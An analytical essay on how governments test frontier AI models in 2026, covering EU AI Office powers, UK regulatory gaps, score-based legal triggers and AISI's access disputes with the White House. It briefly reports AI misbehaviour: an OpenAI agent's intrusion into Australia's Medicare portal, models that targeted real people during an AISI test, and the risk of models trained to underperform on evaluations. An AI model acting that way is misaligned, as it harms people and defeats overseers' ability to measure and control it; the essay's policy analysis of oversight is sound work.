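The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not enforce them. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained that power. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report, sets out the articles involved:

- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information from a developer.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and request access for that purpose.
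- Article 93 lets it require corrective measures, which can include taking a model off the market.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

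Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model only to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must deal with risks such as cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, but they don't need the office's approval before releasing a model.

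A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, and the delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

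The office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office doesn't appear to have used its power to evaluate a model yet, at least publicly. Sending questions first is sensible, since the answers may show which models need a test, but it means nobody has seen how a compulsory evaluation would work.

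The EU evaluation unit's capacity is also a concern, because a legal right to access a model is of little use without people who can build realistic tests for it. The unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. That happened in July, before the office could enforce the rules, so it is weak evidence that the office's powers don't work. Now that the office can enforce them, it would be much harder to excuse the EU learning of a similar incident that way.

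### Britain's gaps and plans

In Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, a House of Commons committee praised AISI but found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps:

- **Before release:** no definitions of acceptable harm and risk, no statutory access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, weak controls on training and internal use, and no requirement to provide evidence of safety.
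- **At release and afterwards:** no compulsory incident reporting, no power to restrict or halt a model, and too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
- **For people affected:** inadequate routes to compensation, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee argued that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. A government would most need its own test result to affect the decision to release a model when it disagrees with the company, but today the company can release the model anyway.

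The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator, and did not treat it as the body that should settle such disagreements. It wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must decide what level of risk is acceptable. This suggests a regulator separate from AISI. AISI's scientists could then keep working closely with developers without also having to punish them, and AISI could more easily admit that a result was uncertain. But the regulator would still depend on AISI's expertise, and a company under investigation might become more guarded with AISI if it knew that the regulator would see everything.

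A new regulator would join many that already deal with AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the existing law as patchy and confused, with no single body coordinating the regulators that handle some harms from AI.

The UK government has moved towards legislation, but not towards most of what the Commons committee wants. In September it rejected a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham to support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Later that month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

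On 12 October, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, the review of serious incidents, and AI-driven risks to essential services (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Ministers were still working out many of the details. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks pointed out that the effect would depend on which organisations the rules covered and how they defined "frontier" and "incident". She also argued that companies can't report what they haven't noticed, citing an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to come to light.

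These amendments would help with incident reporting, one of the ten gaps. Nothing in Narayan's announcement would let AISI demand access to a model or let a minister stop a release. A British access power would also be hard to enforce because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The EU deals with this by applying its rules to any company that sells there. Britain could do the same, but its market is smaller, so threatening to close it would put less pressure on developers.

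### Why it is hard to turn a score into a legal trigger

None of these regimes bars developers from releasing a model that scores above a certain level on a government test. The EU Act and the FRONTIER Act use computing power to decide which developers have duties, and leave officials or auditors to judge danger. Executive Order 14409 does use a capability test, but the result leads only to an invitation.

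Lawmakers like to measure models by the computing power used to train them, because a developer can calculate it in advance and a court can check it. But it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, and it leaves out the computing power used when the model runs, which can raise its score on hacking tests considerably.

A test score measures the danger more directly, but it depends on how the test is run. Suppose a law set a threshold at half the maximum score on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark. When Japan's institute first tested GLM-5.3, the model scored 3.8%, far below that threshold. After the institute corrected its set-up, the model scored 52.1%, just above it. A law would have to specify the software, the token budget and the number of attempts, or a developer could challenge any score it disliked. But testers keep changing these conditions because old tests become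 too easy and models learn to use more tokens.

The law must also define what counts as the same model. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. If the legal limit were half of attempts, the first would have passed and the second failed, even though the difference could be due to chance. If every checkpoint needed a new test, developers would have to test constantly, but if none did, they could get approval for an early version and release a stronger one.

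Even a perfectly stable test leaves the question of how much certainty to require before acting. A simple rule is to act when the chance that a model is over the line exceeds

D / (D + M)

where D is the cost of acting against a model that is under the line, and M is the harm that acting would prevent if the model is over it. Suppose the line is 25%, and a model scores 22% with a standard error of 3 points. The chance that its true figure is over the line is about 16%. If the consequence is another month of testing, and missing a dangerous model would be 19 times as costly as an unnecessary month, officials should act at anything above 5%, so they should order the tests. If the consequence is a ban, and the two mistakes would be equally costly, they should wait until the chance exceeds 50%.

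The same score can therefore justify more testing but not a ban, which is a good argument for a series of triggers with increasingly serious consequences. Putting numbers on D and M is the hard part, since a developer and a regulator will probably disagree about both.

A test score also doesn't establish the kind of harm that a law describes. To use the power in Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. AISI's ranges show that a model can take over an undefended network, but not that anyone is about to use it against a hospital or that the hospital's defences would fail. If courts required that much evidence, today's government tests could rarely justify blocking a model. If they required less, they would have to rely heavily on expert predictions that developers would dispute.

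Secrecy makes those disputes harder to resolve. A developer that can't see the questions can't check whether the test was broken or whether a grader misread an answer. Showing it the questions would spoil the test and could reveal how to carry out an attack. The NSA's threshold avoids this problem for now because designation doesn't require anyone to do anything. If designation could block a release, developers would have a strong claim to see the evidence.

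The testing agency could partly resolve this conflict by publishing its method, the types of task and the required score, while keeping the actual tasks secret. The developer could practise on similar public tasks, and if it appealed, security-cleared experts from outside the agency could rerun the secret ones. The research centres proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would supply such experts. The developer would still have to trust experts it hadn't chosen, without seeing the evidence they examined.

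Legal obligations triggered by test scores would also give developers a reason to score low. A company could train a model to deliberately underperform on the tests, or give testers a version that worked poorly with their tools. A law that relied on scores would therefore have to guarantee testers the fine-tuning access they often lack now.

### The case for binding powers, and the case against

The best argument for binding powers is that a voluntary system gives governments the least information about the companies they most need to examine. A developer with something to hide can decline a test, hand over the model too late or limit what testers can do. Companies that cooperate may release their models later than competitors that don't, whereas a law can impose the same delay on all of them. A British right of access would also have been useful in 2026, when the Trump administration asked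 American developers not to give AISI their unreleased models. But a legal duty might only have forced those companies to choose between breaking British law and refusing the administration's request.

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to how much access it has already given governments, including regular contact with developers' staff. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require an engineer to volunteer that the testers are looking in the wrong place. Companies that expected a fine might bring lawyers into every conversation and provide only what the law required.

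This is a serious drawback, but probably not a decisive one. A government could keep voluntary research partnerships and use compulsory powers only when a company refused. The EU's arrangement could work this way, since the office can start with questions and keep its right to test in reserve. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative, though it is unknown whether that will last after the first fine.

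Opponents also worry that governments would misuse the power to stop a model. That worry is reasonable in the United States, where the administration has already acted against Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company's draft shows more fear that the government would treat Anthropic unfairly than concern about whether it could enforce rules on everyone. But the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model even without any of these bills in force. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could limit what officials do, even as it gives them new powers.

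These arguments are stronger for some powers than for others. The case for compulsory access and incident reporting is strong, because both give the government information without committing it to a particular response, and a mistaken demand does a company relatively little harm. Testers would still have to protect the models from theft. The case for an automatic ban above a certain score is weak, because one faulty test set-up could block a safe model or clear a dangerous one. A temporary hold is more defensible. If a test found a serious danger, officials could delay the release for a few weeks while a second team repeated the test, and would need a court's approval to delay it any longer.

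## Whether testing expertise gives governments lasting influence

Outside the European Union, governments mostly can't require developers to share their models, so their influence depends largely on whether developers want their help. Supporters of public testing think a good enough tester becomes too useful for developers to refuse. Sceptics think a tester without legal power keeps its access only until someone more powerful objects. After such an objection in autumn 2026, AISI went several weeks without assured early access to new American models.

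### How expertise could earn access

A skilled outside team finds flaws that a company's own staff missed. In March 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan gave no figure, but both companies have described fixing problems that government testers found. Because this help is free, a company that receives it has a good reason to submit its next model too.

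Government testers can also build classified knowledge into their tests, which a developer can't easily buy elsewhere.

AISI also supplies tools that other testers use. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running and scoring evaluations, which anyone can use or change for free. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped that Inspect would become "a building block" for other institutes and researchers, according to *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Two years later, AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reported that more than 240 people had contributed to the code and that a companion collection held over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, including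 the American one, also use it.

This gives AISI some influence over organisations it has no authority over. When testers in several countries use the same software, AISI's decisions about what a test should record and how to isolate an agent become their defaults. Testers can change these defaults, but many will keep them.

Supporters think these advantages reinforce one another. Early access to models helps AISI build better tests, better tests attract skilled staff, and skilled staff give companies more reason to share their next model. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (July 2026) that AISI was so trusted that it was the only body outside the United States to have received early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They also credited it with bringing together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report. On this view,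 AISI gives Britain more influence on AI than the country's own AI industry would.

### Why that access might not last

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still object that AISI's access depends on the developer's goodwill and the consent of the developer's home government, neither of which AISI controls.

Luke Cavanaugh co-wrote both the July article and a much more cautious one in November, in which he and Camilleri wrote that AISI could no longer take privileged access for granted. The White House had intervened in the four months between the two articles, while AISI had become no less skilled.

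AISI's parent ministry does not seem to have expected this. DSIT (2026) listed ten principal risks in its annual report for the year to March 2026, and losing access to unreleased models was not among them. It rated the risk from geopolitical conditions as "unlikely" but high-impact. The omission suggests that officials did not consider loss of access one of the department's most serious risks, though they may still have considered it, since the list covers a large department with many other responsibilities.

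Another objection is that access doesn't guarantee influence. In the House of Commons in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The criticism is hard to assess without knowing what AISI saw. It may never have received the model, it may have tested for other dangers, or it may have warned xAI without success. In January, an MP asked whether xAI and three other developers had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament).

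### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. According to AWS (2026), anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1, but only approved users could use Claude Mythos 5.1, which kept its full cyber and biology capabilities. Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release.

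AISI could still test Fable 5.1 after its release, as any customer could, but only with the public version's safeguards in place.

Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The announcement gave no reason for excluding AISI, which had received early access to Mythos models in the spring. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. The news raised fears in Britain that reviews of frontier models would be left to the US government alone (Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

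OpenAI made the opposite choice that same week. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after AISI had tested it.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

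A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, as Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reported.

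The security reason is the most substantial. If a model is good at finding software flaws, defenders have a reason to look for those flaws before anyone else can. But AISI's tests don't give attackers access to the model unless it leaks, so this doesn't explain why AISI couldn't test at the same time, as it did alongside its American counterpart in 2024. The complaint about globalists doesn't apply well to AISI, which is part of an American ally's national government.

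The request became public two days after Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to these releases and wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

Despite the dispute, on 28 September AISI released its findings on Astra's simulated attacks, based on access it already had.

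On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to preserve this access. When Bloomberg asked whether the access would last, Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

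### What remains disputed

It isn't clear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI because the White House asked it to. Kommersant and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) both present the decision as a response to a White House request in September, which Kommersant places at the end of the month. But Anthropic released the model on 1 September, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) had reported AISI's exclusion by 9 September.

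Either the administration had made an earlier request in private, or Anthropic acted before anyone asked. The official's remark to Politico that this had been policy for "every new frontier model" supports the first explanation. However, OpenAI let AISI test Astra before release, so either the policy was new, it had exceptions, or American agencies had already finished with Astra.

Events over the summer make the second explanation plausible. According to Jones, the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its safeguards. Bloomberg described the ban as stopping Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The administration later lifted it, but after that experience Anthropic might well hesitate to give its next model to British civil servants, even without a new instruction.

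Reports also differ on how forceful the request was and which companies it affected. Politico said the White House "asked", while Butcher wrote that it "ordered". Butcher's account of the reversal includes Google DeepMind, but the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. Neither figure shows when AISI next received an unreleased model. AISI's October study of Mythos 5's behaviour also covered Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but both had been out for weeks.

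The terms of the October arrangement are even less clear. AISI might now test alongside American agencies, or it might still have to wait for them to finish. If it waits, "before release" could mean anything from a month to a few hours before. The administration has not publicly explained the change. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times.

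### What a developer gains and risks by sharing a model

A simple way to think about a company's decision is that it shares an unreleased model with a foreign government's testers when

F + R + A > D + L + G

F is the value of the flaws the testers find, R is the benefit to the company's reputation, and A is the value of avoiding stricter regulation. On the other side, D is the harm from delay, L is the risk of leaks or accidents, and G is the harm from displeasing the company's own government. Nobody can measure all of these, but we can ask which changed in 2026.

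| Term | Before September | September and October |
|---|---|---|
| F: flaws found | High, judging by the repairs both companies described | No sign of a fall; AISI found Astra's simulated attacks |
| R: reputation | Positive | Probably higher, since skipping AISI made headlines |
| A: regulation avoided | Modest, because Britain had no law for frontier AI | Perhaps slightly higher, as ministers planned new reporting rules |
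| D: delay | Often a week or less of testing | No known change |
| L: leaks and accidents | Higher after AISI's July incident | Probably lower after AISI's new controls on 1 October |
| G: own government's displeasure | Low in spring; higher after the summer export ban | Much higher in September, lower again in October |

The term G changed most. The October reversal supports this explanation, because Britain reported that its access was secure once the White House no longer objected.

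AISI's July incident is the best alternative explanation and may have made Anthropic more cautious, but it doesn't explain why the White House asked both companies to hold back. One of Anthropic's models had targeted real people during an AISI test, so the company had reason to worry about giving AISI another. The timing also fits, since Britain announced the restored access less than two weeks after AISI tightened its controls. But OpenAI, one of whose models had also misbehaved in that test, still gave AISI its most capable model in September. The American official also didn't mention the incident, although it would have been an easy justification.

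AISI can improve some of these terms by finding more flaws, working faster and preventing leaks. It can't do much about G, which can easily outweigh the rest. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year abroad and thinks that defying its government carries a 1% chance of a three-month export ban. The expected loss is $25 million, far more than a few weeks of outside testing would cost the company.

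The British government can influence G, and apparently did when Narayan lobbied Washington. AISI's reputation may have helped, since it is easier to argue for a tester's access when the other side respects its work. If so, the expertise mattered, but a minister had to use it. The White House may instead have had other reasons to want better relations with London that month.

The risk of leaks is a weaker reason to exclude AISI than it seems. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. If that is right, keeping models away from AISI removes one possible target but leaves a larger one, the companies. Irving's former employer would benefit from this argument, but the companies are best placed to rebut it.

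### The American centre and the White House

The American centre, now called CAISI, has much less money than Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) but has the backing of the US government. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. AISI gives its own funding as £66 million a year, plus priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

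The White House wanted American agencies to get access before AISI, even though AISI would have been first on expertise and resources. Those agencies include the NSA as well as CAISI, so AISI was not simply losing out to a smaller team. Still, this suggests that a developer's home government has an advantage that a foreign government can't buy with a bigger testing budget.

A small budget limits the centre's staff more than its computing. A full cyber evaluation of the kind described earlier costs a little over $5,000 to run, so $10 million would pay for nearly 2,000 of them. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the same money would pay for 40 people and nothing else. These specialists have to design the tests, read the transcripts and check whether the results make sense.

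The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, its new director lost the job within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director while running the rest of the agency. A developer that wants to discuss a sensitive finding might not know who will be in charge when its next model is ready.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts serve the public best. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

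Others argue, with some reason, that working closely with the president's staff could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A finding may change nothing if it reaches only a small office in the Commerce Department, but the White House could act on it the same week. The administration also hasn't explained how it will check whether companies keep the voluntary safety promises they made in September. It could give that job to CAISSI, which would make the centre much harder for developers to ignore.

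AISI is also close to political power. It belongs to a ministry, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in November Burnham read parts of its directors' letter to MPs. Critics of the American arrangement worry less about closeness than about the possibility that officials will decide what the centre finds or what it can report. AISI has published an embarrassing account of its own accident and unflattering results about several companies it depends on. Because the American centre's reports are restricted, outsiders have less reason to assume that it could publish an unwelcome result.

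No public evidence shows that the White House has changed any of the centre's findings. But informal reporting makes interference hard to detect, because instructions may not be written down. A formal arrangement with a published rule on who approves reports would still give the White House the centre's advice, with less doubt about the results.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is some evidence that the company values the centre's work, and that developers do more than tolerate government tests. But OpenAI may also have asked because it prefers one federal tester to a collection of state rules, so the request doesn't show that it would welcome a tester with the power to delay a release.

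### Pay, recruitment and leadership

AISI pays less than the private sector but has hired more than 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from AI developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. Irving and AISI's research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, AISI grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in about two years.

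People who have worked for a developer know how it builds models and where its own tests are likely to be weak. They may also have friends there or hope to return. A tester who wants a job at a company has a reason not to annoy it. Rules about shareholdings and waiting periods can reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it, because there are only a few employers at the frontier. Refusing to hire former developer staff would be worse, because AISI would lose much of the knowledge that makes it worth consulting.

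Access to unreleased models probably helps make up for AISI's lower pay. If so, a long interruption in access would damage AISI's expertise as well as its current work, because researchers who could study new models only after release could do much of the same work at a university or non-profit. The virtuous circle that supporters describe could therefore run in reverse, but an interruption of 17 or even 40 days is too short to show whether it would.

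AISI has also changed leaders fairly often. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, became interim director general for AI in the parent ministry, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026, Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, helped to set up the institute, and his background suits an organisation whose access now depends partly on diplomacy.

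Ilott's promotion may even have helped AISI, since it put someone who understood the institute in charge of wider AI policy. Other staff are harder to replace, and if an institute's influence depends on their expertise, it could lose influence when they resign. Irving had left by October, and Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on AISI's strategy for two years, was due to leave that month to run the Cooperative AI Foundation.

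### Competition from private evaluators

Developers can also take their models to private evaluators. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test frontier models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect AISI to face growing competition from American non-profits and other public bodies. An American evaluator has an advantage in a dispute like September's, because a company can share a model with it and send nothing to a foreign government.

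AISI has made this competition easier by giving away its tools. A new evaluator can start with Inspect and hundreds of existing tests instead of spending months building its own software. This improves testing, but it makes AISI easier to replace for routine evaluations. AISI remains harder to replace where tests depend on classified knowledge or are meant to inform the British government.

Private evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill. METR, for instance, accepted OpenAI's right to approve the text of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. If every evaluator needs the developer's permission, developers can favour those that ask for less access or are less likely to publish something awkward. More competition among evaluators could then weaken all of them, including government ones.

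AISI's influence through its tools is more secure than its access to models. The White House could ask companies to withhold a model, but it couldn't take Inspect away from the organisations already using it. But those organisations could also keep using and changing Inspect without AISI. Inspect also affects how people test models, but that doesn't mean it affects whether companies release them.

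Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on testing before release. It could help British firms become trusted evaluators, advise on standards for government purchases, and lead research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think it could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. This is a sensible precaution against another dispute, but it would be a poor replacement for early access. An institute that sees models only after release can't warn the developer or its own ministers in time, and its methods would gradually fall behind the models they are meant to test.

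### What would change each side's mind

The October reversal alone shouldn't change anyone's mind, because both sides can explain it. Supporters can argue that Washington gave way because AISI's work was too valuable to lose, and sceptics can answer that AISI recovered its access only when Washington allowed it to. The events of September are more informative, because AISI's access became uncertain while its expertise stayed much the same. That is strong evidence that expertise doesn't guarantee access when the developer's government objects, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless in other cases.

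Supporters should become less confident if a developer withholds a model from AISI without any government asking it to, especially if it gives the same model to a private evaluator. That would suggest the company no longer considers AISI's tests worth the trouble. Supporters should also worry if AISI formally keeps its access but receives models too late for its findings to affect a release.

Sceptics should reconsider if AISI keeps its access through another disagreement between London and Washington. It would be stronger evidence if a company delayed a profitable release because of an AISI finding and both the company and AISI confirmed the reason. A known repair to a model is weaker evidence, since companies have their own reasons to fix embarrassing flaws.

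If closeness to the White House helps the American centre, as some people think it will, the centre should get a larger budget and a permanent director. If it has neither within a year or so, their argument will look much weaker. Critics should be reassured if the centre publishes a finding that is plainly inconvenient for an American developer or the administration.

Much of this is hard to observe while the British government refuses to name the models AISI is testing. There are good reasons for secrecy before a release, since a company may not want competitors to know that a model exists, but they are much weaker afterwards. A month after each major release, AISI could publish whether it received the model in advance, how many days it had to test it, and whether American agencies tested it first.
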